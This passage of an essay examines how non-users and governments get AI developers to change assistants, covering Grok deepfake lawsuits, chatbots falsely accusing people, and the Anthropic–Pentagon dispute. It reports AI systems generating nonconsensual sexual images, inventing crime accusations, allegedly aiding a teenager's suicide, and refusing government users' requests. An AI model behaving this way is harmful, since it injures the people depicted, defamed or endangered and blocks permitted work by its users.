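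Part of the delay protects the accused company, which has a right to respond before Ofcom decides. Ofcom can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so it has good reason to want a decision that survives a challenge. But someone whose picture was circulating in January still had no finding from this process by October.

Offlimits, a Dutch expertise center on online sexual abuse, sued the companies behind X and Grok because it considered regulators too slow, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). It sent the companies a written demand on February 4 and received no reply until after it had served a summons. On March 6, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could make intimate images of real people without consent.

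When the two sides met on March 9, the lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. A developer needs these details to find a fault, but many people who see only the finished image cannot supply them. Offlimits could, because it had used Grok that same day to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing.

The companies replied that they had tried the same prompts and Grok had refused. The judge thought the doubt remained, which is sensible given how much an assistant's answers can vary. The companies had also argued that no safeguard could be completely effective, and the judge pointed out that this contradicted their claim that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material.

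On March 26, seven weeks after the demand, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also prohibited generating or distributing in the Netherlands any images that Dutch law treats as child pornography. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed, up to €10 million. xAI had argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what the tool can do, so it is the right party to stop it, whether or not xAI is also liable for the images.

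The case was easier for victims because Offlimits did not have to name anyone it represented, so no woman had to draw attention to a picture she wanted to disappear. It also helped that the claim about real people rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, under which a person's picture is personal data even if that person has never used the service.

The order protects only people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) reads it as a worldwide ban in effect, because Grok doesn't check where the people in photos live. xAI could in principle try to identify them and apply the ban only to those living in the Netherlands, although that would require collecting more data about strangers.

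In the United States, courts have mostly ruled on preliminary questions. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok's images or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Another ruling found that women suing xAI reasonably feared retaliation and let them keep their names secret, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. A Minnesota law effective August 1 bans apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualized images, and xAI failed to block it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

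In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon filed what *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the product with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The courts have not decided either case.

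In another suit, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges that Grok posted sexualized images of her, some with her hijab removed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says she reported the images around January 2, after which the companies hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. She has not yet proved this.

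Musk's companies continue to put the responsibility on users. In July, xAI sued a man for using Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November, the business denied liability in a British lawmaker's case (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*). Suing an abusive user may deter others, but it doesn't replace a safeguard, because a victim often can't find out who typed the prompt.

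### False statements about people

People have a harder time discovering an assistant's false statements about them than pictures of them that are public. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, learned what ChatGPT would write about him only by asking it. Its answer included the false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, along with true details such as his home town. Holmen was the user in that conversation, but he feared what his neighbors might read about him if they used the assistant.

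The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf in March 2025. It argued mainly that the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and that a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse a false accusation of murder. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story about him. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. An outsider can hardly check this, and even the developer may find it difficult to settle.

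Defamation law requires more than a false statement. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, Walters had not shown that it harmed him, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The ruling is defensible on those facts, but it gives little help to someone when a user believes a false answer about them and tells nobody.

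Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, had better evidence of harm. It sued Google because the AI-written summaries above Google's search results included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this. Most people who lose a job or a sale never learn why, so a business whose customers give their reasons is unusually well placed to sue.

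Meta's AI assistant falsely linked the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. He complained in August 2024 and sued in April 2025. A senior Meta executive then apologized and admitted that the company's first fix had not addressed the underlying problem. Meta settled in August 2025 and made Starbuck an adviser on political bias in its AI. The role gave one complainant influence over answers that had nothing to do with him, and Meta probably would not have offered it to someone with no following.

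Some remedies harm other people. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery he had helped to expose. Another was that of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

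A filter that blocks a name affects everyone who shares it. Another Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write a cover letter with his name at the bottom, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used it to draft a report. The block also kept ChatGPT from giving the true story of the mayor's whistleblowing. Of the blocked names, only David Mayer drew wide publicity, as people online wondered why it was blocked. OpenAI restored that name within days, saying a tool had flagged it by mistake.

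A narrower filter could block only answers that combine the false accusation with details that identify the man, such as his job or town. It would miss some versions of the accusation, so the developer would have to accept a few more errors about him to avoid blocking answers about everyone who shares his name. If the accusation is murder, temporarily blocking the name may still be right while staff build something better.

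### Likenesses, copyright and grieving families

Rights holders can often get a developer to change a product faster than ordinary people can. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on September 30, 2025, living people had to agree before others could use their likeness, but film studios and other rights holders had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. The rights holders objected, and within days Sam Altman promised them more control, closer to the opt-in rule for likenesses.

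Dead public figures had neither protection. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said that representatives of other historical figures could ask it to exclude them. Ten days before the announcement, Zelda Williams had made a similar plea about videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. The family of someone less famous might have no estate to request an exclusion, and would first have to discover the video.

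Families who sue after a user's suicide are another kind of third party. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, after finding his long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it discouraged him from seeking help and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the day they sued and introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

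Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, responded more slowly and went further. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. The company added safety measures at the time, and in November 2025 it barred minors from open-ended chats. Other families had sued by then, and US regulators had begun asking questions, so her lawsuit was probably one of several causes of the ban.

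Parental controls let some third parties intervene before anything goes wrong. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can limit certain features and may receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. But the parent must first know that the teenager has an account, and the controls don't help the families of adult users.

These lawsuits can also expose conversations that the families would otherwise keep private. Unlike the contractor in the opening example, the families had the transcripts, which was an important advantage.

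### Where a non-user can complain

A person who finds a harmful output can report it to the developer or the platform even if no special law provides for this. Several laws require a response or give people an authority to complain to, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can lead to | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR request, then complaint | Anyone whose personal data the company handles | Correction, deletion, an order or a lawsuit | Since May 2018 |
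| Notice under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | Anyone who finds illegal content on a platform | Removal, with reasons | Fully since February 2024 |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Action by a market-surveillance authority | From August 2, 2026, in the Act as adopted |
| Contact point in the EU's AI code of practice | Copyright holders and their representatives | A reply from developers that signed the copyright chapter | Code published in July 2025 |
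| US Take It Down Act | People shown in intimate images without consent | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Platform duty since May 19, 2026 |

The GDPR is probably the best fit for complaints about false statements, since it covers people who never agreed to anything and normally requires developers to answer requests within a month. Its weakness is that developers can't simply delete one false association from a trained model.

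The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) fits images on X better than an answer in a private chat. IT-Online explains that people in the EU can also complain to their country's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the law. The European Commission opened its own DSA investigation on January 26, 2026, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A case about risk management may change the product for everyone without deciding what X owes to an individual woman.

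The AI Act's right to complain covers only breaches of the Act, and the Act has no general ban on an assistant making false statements about people. The authority has to take complaints into account in its work, but it doesn't have to compensate the person who complained or order a correction for them.

Copyright holders have a more specific channel. The code of practice, which helps developers show that they meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models, commits signatories to name a contact point and handle well-supported complaints within a reasonable time. But signing the code is voluntary. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's rules took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them.

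Under the copyright chapter, a photographer who thinks a developer has misused her pictures can complain to a named contact point, but the chapter has no similar provision for the people in those pictures. A developer could close this gap without a new law by accepting their complaints through the same contact point.

The American law has a different gap. The Take It Down Act might cover full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Reuters' reporters did not ask Grok for, but a humiliating picture of a colleague in a bikini could fall outside it. Britain is trying to make platforms act earlier, and Ofcom (2026) warned them in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Neither approach covers an image that someone makes privately and never posts.

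### Does power speed up a remedy

The delays in these cases vary too much to support a simple rule, but they suggest that a third party gets a quicker answer with a legal right, fame or an organization behind the complaint.

| Complaint | Outcome | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Outcry over Grok's public images | Editing limit for all users on X | 12 days from India's demand |
| King estate and Sora | Pause on depictions of King | 16 days from launch |
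| Raine family's lawsuit | Parental controls in ChatGPT | 5 weeks |
| Offlimits' demand to xAI and X | Court injunction | 7 weeks |
| Robby Starbuck's complaint to Meta | Settlement and an advisory role | 1 year |
| Mark Walters' lawsuit | Ruling for OpenAI | 2 years |

Fame is the weakest of the three explanations. Grok produced sexualized images of Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris even though both are famous. Ashley St. Clair, a well-known commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, complained publicly on January 5. When she sued ten days later, xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Starbuck waited a year despite having a large audience.

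A legal right is not enough either. Dutch law already banned the creation of deepfake nudes without consent before Grok's editing feature appeared, yet the companies answered Offlimits only after it took them to court. Walters had a right to sue for defamation but lost. Offlimits could act on the Dutch ban because it had lawyers, a director who could appear in court and people able to test the product on the day it mattered. Legal costs need not be enormous. The court ordered the companies to pay Offlimits only €2,226.57, though this was a standard award and may not have covered its lawyers' fees.

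The first row is the clearest counterexample. Most of the women in Grok's images were not famous, had won no case and belonged to no common organization, but X changed the public account within two weeks. It helped them that the harm was public. Journalists could count the images, ministers could look at them, and X could not plausibly deny that they existed. Once the behavior was mostly confined to the app and website, getting an order against it required a lawsuit with a new demonstration.

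Visibility may therefore explain more than status does, although organizations are often what makes a harm visible. The comparison is also biased toward dramatic cases. A developer may correct hundreds of answers after ordinary people write in, or ignore thousands of their complaints, without anyone outside hearing of it. To find out, someone would have to draw a random sample of reports from non-users and compare how long each person waited, whether the fix worked, and whether a lawyer wrote on their behalf. Developers have those reports and could publish the results without naming anyone.

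## Governments: laws, contracts and informal pressure

The women in Grok's images had little power over X, so it helped that ministers and regulators complained too. But officials also complain on their own behalf, and an official who can make a company take down a humiliating picture may also be able to make it suppress an embarrassing answer about a minister.

Governments complain in four main ways, which differ in who can contest the demand and how much the public finds out.

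| Form | How it works | Who can contest it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | Sets duties for every developer of a certain kind | Developers, and in some countries anyone it affects | The text, usually before it takes effect |
| Order in one case | Tells a company to remove, correct or block something | The company, and sometimes the people who lose access | Sometimes the order, sometimes only its effect |
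| Condition of purchase | Limits government business to developers that accept certain terms | Bidders and contractors | The general policy, but rarely the negotiations |
| Informal pressure | An official asks, criticizes or threatens without using a legal power | Hardly anyone, because there is no formal decision | Whatever one side reveals |

### China's rules and their complaint procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Assistants must uphold "core socialist values" and may not, among other things, incite people to subvert state power. A service that could influence public opinion must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithms.

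China's Measures are unusually explicit about complaints. Providers must offer an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the result. Users can also complain to the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, fix the problem by methods such as further training, and report it. A draft gave providers three months to retrain the model, but the final version sets no deadline. On paper, a man whom a Chinese assistant wrongly linked to a fraud has a clearer way to pursue a complaint than he would in the United States.

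Someone else can use the same route to report that an assistant criticized the Communist Party. Under a 2024 technical standard for compliance, an assistant should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Some of the acceptable questions are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the assistant refuse all political questions.

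Anyone can read the Measures, and regulators took public comments on the draft. But users can't see which subjects a developer has filtered to comply. Chinese courts don't hear direct challenges to regulations of this kind, though a company can contest a penalty. A good complaint procedure can therefore coexist with censorship, because it enforces whatever the rules are.

### Turkey's order against Grok

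In July 2025, Grok answered questions on X with vulgar insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on July 9 a court ordered a block under Turkey's internet law, citing public order. Some early reports described a ban on all of Grok, but Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts.

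The order was narrow and had a stated legal basis, and the press reported it within hours. But the law behind it is harder to defend. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, so the legal system treats the head of state's complaint as more serious than a similar one from almost anyone else. A company can object to an order like this before another judge of the same rank. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, criticized that closed system of review in 2017.

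Blocking 50 posts also did not change how Grok would answer later questions. xAI did change Grok for users everywhere that week, by removing an instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect statements. But the company was facing a much larger outcry over antisemitic posts, and nobody outside it can tell how much the Turkish order contributed to the change.

### What the US government buys

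President Trump's July 23, 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model's developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma.

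The White House budget office issued guidance on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance requires vendors to supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as the model's weights. It also calls for a way for government users to report answers that break the two principles. A vendor that doesn't comply can lose its contract and may have to pay for removing its system.

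A government may reasonably decide what its own staff should use, just as a hospital may ask for an assistant that doesn't joke with patients. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. American constitutional law supports this distinction. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the program.

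"Neutral" has no agreed meaning, so an official could call an answer about climate change or gender ideological while a developer considers it accurate. A company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the version that satisfied the government, and it doesn't have to announce the change. A losing bidder can protest and a vendor can dispute the end of its contract, but ordinary users have neither option when their assistant changes as a side effect.

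### A senator's letter about Gemma

Gemma is a family of small Google models that anyone can download. In October 2025, someone asked a Gemma model whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. The model invented a story about a state trooper and cited links that didn't support it. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive on October 30. She called the answer defamation, asked how it had happened, and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it. She gave Google a week to reply.

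Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within about two days. It said non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended. The model remained available through Google's API and as a download. The withdrawal reduced the number of people likely to see such a story, but Google did not show that it had corrected the model.

Blackburn had a good claim, because the answer falsely accused her of a serious crime. Her case stands out for its speed. Mark Walters spent two years on a lawsuit over a false accusation by ChatGPT and lost, and Robby Starbuck waited a year for a settlement with Meta. Unlike them, Blackburn was a senator on a committee that oversees technology companies. The day before her letter, she had raised similar complaints with a Google executive at that committee's hearing on how officials pressure technology companies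 to suppress speech.

Her letter was public, so it is easier to judge than a phone call would be. But the government made no formal decision, and Google made none that a developer using Gemma in AI Studio could challenge.

### Police requests under a platform's own rules

An official can also ask a company to enforce its own rules. In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review Instagram posts containing "Secrets Not Safe," a song by the rapper Chinx (OS). The song is drill, a style of rap in which young people, many of them Black, often describe street violence. The police said the song could lead to retaliation, but they didn't say it was illegal.

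Meta decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat and removed 52 posts. Its automated systems then removed the song another 112 times. The artist was able to appeal only because of an error at Meta, and a reviewer restored his post. Eight days later, after another police request, Meta took it down again.

The Oversight Board, which Meta funds and whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow, overturned the removal in November 2022, finding too little evidence of a credible threat. The Board also learned through a freedom of information request that the police had sent social media and streaming companies 286 requests about music between June 2021 and May 2022. All were about drill, and 255 (89%) led to removals.

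There is a case for what the police did. They know which groups are fighting and which lyrics refer to a real shooting, and Meta doesn't. Retaliation might also happen before a court could rule. But a court would have asked for evidence and might have heard from the artist. Because the police relied on Meta's rules, they only had to convince Meta, which had little reason to take a risk for one rapper.

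The same method would work with an AI developer. Behavior policies contain broad language about avoiding harm, and an official could cite it in an email asking for more cautious answers about a protest or politician. The resulting change could look exactly like one the developer had made on its own.

### When pressure becomes illegal coercion

In the United States, officials may criticize a company or try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited distributors and asked what action they had taken. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that its notices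 worked as a system of censorship.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this principle to pressure on a group's business partners. The NRA alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. A plaintiff has to show conduct that someone could reasonably understand in context as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

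Even that victory had limited value, because an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim for damages in July 2025. The court found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for Vullo to know she was breaking it.

People whose speech is removed must also show that they have standing, meaning the right to bring the case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over years of messages in which federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing. The platforms had begun moderating such posts before much of the pressure, so the users had to link a particular official's request to a particular restriction. They also had to show that this was likely to happen again, because they wanted a court order against future pressure.

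If an assistant stops answering questions about a minister under investigation, a journalist who wants to sue would need an official's messages to prove there was a threat, and the developer's internal records to prove that the threat caused the change. The developer might truthfully say that it was already planning to make the assistant more careful about accusations.

Blackburn's letter would probably survive a legal challenge. In 2023, a federal appeals court considered a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren asking Amazon to change how it promoted a book with false claims about Covid-19. The court found no coercion, partly because a single senator can't impose a penalty. That is sound reasoning about formal power, but a company facing several investigations may not see a senator's letter as mere advice.

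The law is also unsettled on how far an assistant's answers are protected as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in the lawsuit over the death of Megan Garcia's son declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over a condition of purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed some uses that the public product's terms didn't, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed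 only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits technically.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with the limits in place. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

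In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition.

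The Pentagon was mainly concerned that a private company could interfere with lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company could disable or alter its model during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argues that a vendor can't keep control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

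Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but the government went much further. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. By then, the announcements had alarmed customers with no Pentagon work, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about them.

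The people most exposed to mass surveillance were third parties with no part in these negotiations. They depended on a contract between a company and an agency, and few of them would ever have read it.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts and got opposite results.

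| Question | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the statute? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No, it needed a chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |
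| Was the action lawful? | No | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |

The statutes' wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company with an awkward contract fits much more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary." But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the broader statute didn't authorize the action either, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

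The courts also disagreed about Claude. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains values and restrictions into its models, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon could therefore fear that Claude would fail when needed. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that a delivered model can't change by itself and that Anthropic can't access it or switch it off. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had worked to fix those refusals.

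Lin's findings answer the fear of a remote off switch well, but they are less convincing against the fear that Anthropic might train a hidden restriction into the next model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each version, but tests can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. This problem affects every developer, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, basing its case instead on distrust of Anthropic in particular.

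On free speech, the two courts drew different conclusions from nearly the same timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon business, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because the company refused the contract term. Lin noted that the Pentagon had also accepted the two limits for two years, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the public criticism prompted the Pentagon to act, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both. In his memo, Michael blamed Anthropic's insistence on its terms, but also its "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

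When motives are mixed, the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly, and found that it had not shown this. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The courts also judged somewhat different actions. The Pentagon might well have dropped Claude over the contract term alone, but the term wouldn't explain why a contractor had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

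Anthropic called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They conflict less than that suggests, because a government has more reason to worry about a supplier's reliability when it can't replace the supplier. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision to say they were "very close" to a deal. A signed contract might have removed the risk, but the Pentagon later argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said.

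In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs did not decide the case and was not supposed to, just as the number of comments is not supposed to decide whether a proposed regulation is adopted.

### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The D.C. Circuit didn't overturn the California ruling, which ordered lasting relief against the designation under the other statute, the wider ban on contractors, and several civilian agencies' decisions to drop Claude. The message to customers has been less clear. Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic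 a supply chain risk, official says* reported in early September that Michael had publicly insisted the label still applied.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

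Anthropic had not changed its two limits by the time of these rulings, but resisting the pressure was expensive. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during an active conflict. A smaller developer might have accepted the term within the three days, and the public might never have known that it had objected.

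### One country's demand and everyone's assistant

A demand from one government can change an assistant for people in other countries, who have no say in choosing that government. Whether it does depends largely on how the developer makes the change. A developer can apply a filter or system prompt in only one country, although users may get around it by disguising their location. Training normally changes the model wherever it runs.

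DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its R1 model for download in January 2025. Copies running on computers outside China still avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, even without the additional filter on DeepSeek's own website. The American company Perplexity retrained a copy on about 300 censored topics and released it the following month. Perplexity could do this because the weights were public, whereas only the developer of a closed model can repair it in this way.

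Courts have disagreed about how far one country's law should apply abroad. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, and a US judge then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Two years later, the EU's highest court ruled that when people have a right under European law to have search results about themselves removed, Google does not have to remove them outside the EU, though the court did not rule out national authorities ordering this. The Dutch ruling against Grok raises the same question, since it may in effect apply worldwide.

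Developers can have a financial reason to change an assistant in every country when only one government demands it. Suppose a country provides $30 million of a developer's yearly revenue and demands that its assistant stop discussing a border dispute. Leaving the country would cost $30 million, and building a separate local version would cost $10 million. Changing the assistant everywhere might cost only $2 million in lost customers, because few people elsewhere ask about that border. This is the cheapest option for the developer, but it lets one government limit what people in other countries can easily find out about the dispute.

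A developer is sometimes right to change an assistant worldwide when one country demands it. If an assistant makes sexual images of real people without their consent, a victim in Kenya has the same reason to object as one in the Netherlands. The developer should then be able to defend the change to people everywhere without relying on the law of the country that demanded it. If its only reason is that one government insists, it should limit the change to that country.

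### How much authority a government's demand should have

Elected governments have a serious argument that their complaints should carry special weight. They answer to voters, including people who never use an assistant, and they can balance interests that a company has reason to ignore. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" had some merit, because nobody elected Amodei to decide what the military may do. Britain's law against creating intimate images without consent shows how a legislature can protect people whom developers had failed.

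But this authority belongs mainly to decisions that a legislature makes in public, and it doesn't automatically extend to every official who complains. The disputed answers in the Erdoğan and Blackburn cases were about the officials themselves. Elections also do little to protect an unpopular minority, or drill artists whose audience is too young to vote. Anthropic's refusal to sell a service for surveillance didn't prevent Congress from authorizing surveillance or the Pentagon from buying from a competitor. The argument against the company would be stronger if it were the only possible supplier.

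These cases suggest five things to check before treating an official demand as more than an ordinary complaint. The demand should state its legal basis, which the London police didn't do. The public should be able to learn of it without a freedom of information request. It should go no further than its reason justifies, but Hegseth's ban on unrelated business did. People who stand to lose something should get notice, unless there is a real emergency. Someone with an interest in contesting the demand should have a way to do so, which *Murthy* shows is often missing even where the law forbids coercion.

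| Demand | Legal basis | Public | Scope | Notice | Route to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures | Yes | Yes | Every public service | Four months from first draft | Against penalties only |
| Turkey's order | Yes | Largely | About 50 posts | No prior hearing | Another judge of the same rank |
| US order on "woke AI" | Yes | Yes | Federal purchases | Over seven months | For bidders and vendors |
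| Blackburn's letter | None | Yes | A whole model | One week to reply | Practically none |
| Police request on drill | None | Only after an inquiry | Every copy of a song | None for the artist | Through the Oversight Board, when Meta referred the case |
| Exclusion of Anthropic | Two statutes | Yes | At first, all contractors' business with it | Three-day ultimatum | Two federal courts |

The five checks can't show that a demand is just, since China's Measures do fairly well on them. They help a developer decide how much to defer to the official position of the person asking. Blackburn's letter fails some of the checks, but her complaint was still a good one because Gemma had invented a story about her. A plumber's complaint would have been good for the same reason. Google could have corrected the model for either of them, and a plumber should be able to get an answer in two days, just as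 a senator can.

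## Advocacy groups and the press as representatives

A plumber whom an assistant falsely accuses of a crime can gain some influence by getting an organization or a newspaper to take up his case. noyb did this for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and Offlimits did it for women without having to name them. But the people a group claims to represent may disagree with it or not know it is speaking for them, and a developer can't easily tell when this is the case.

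### How groups make a complaint effective

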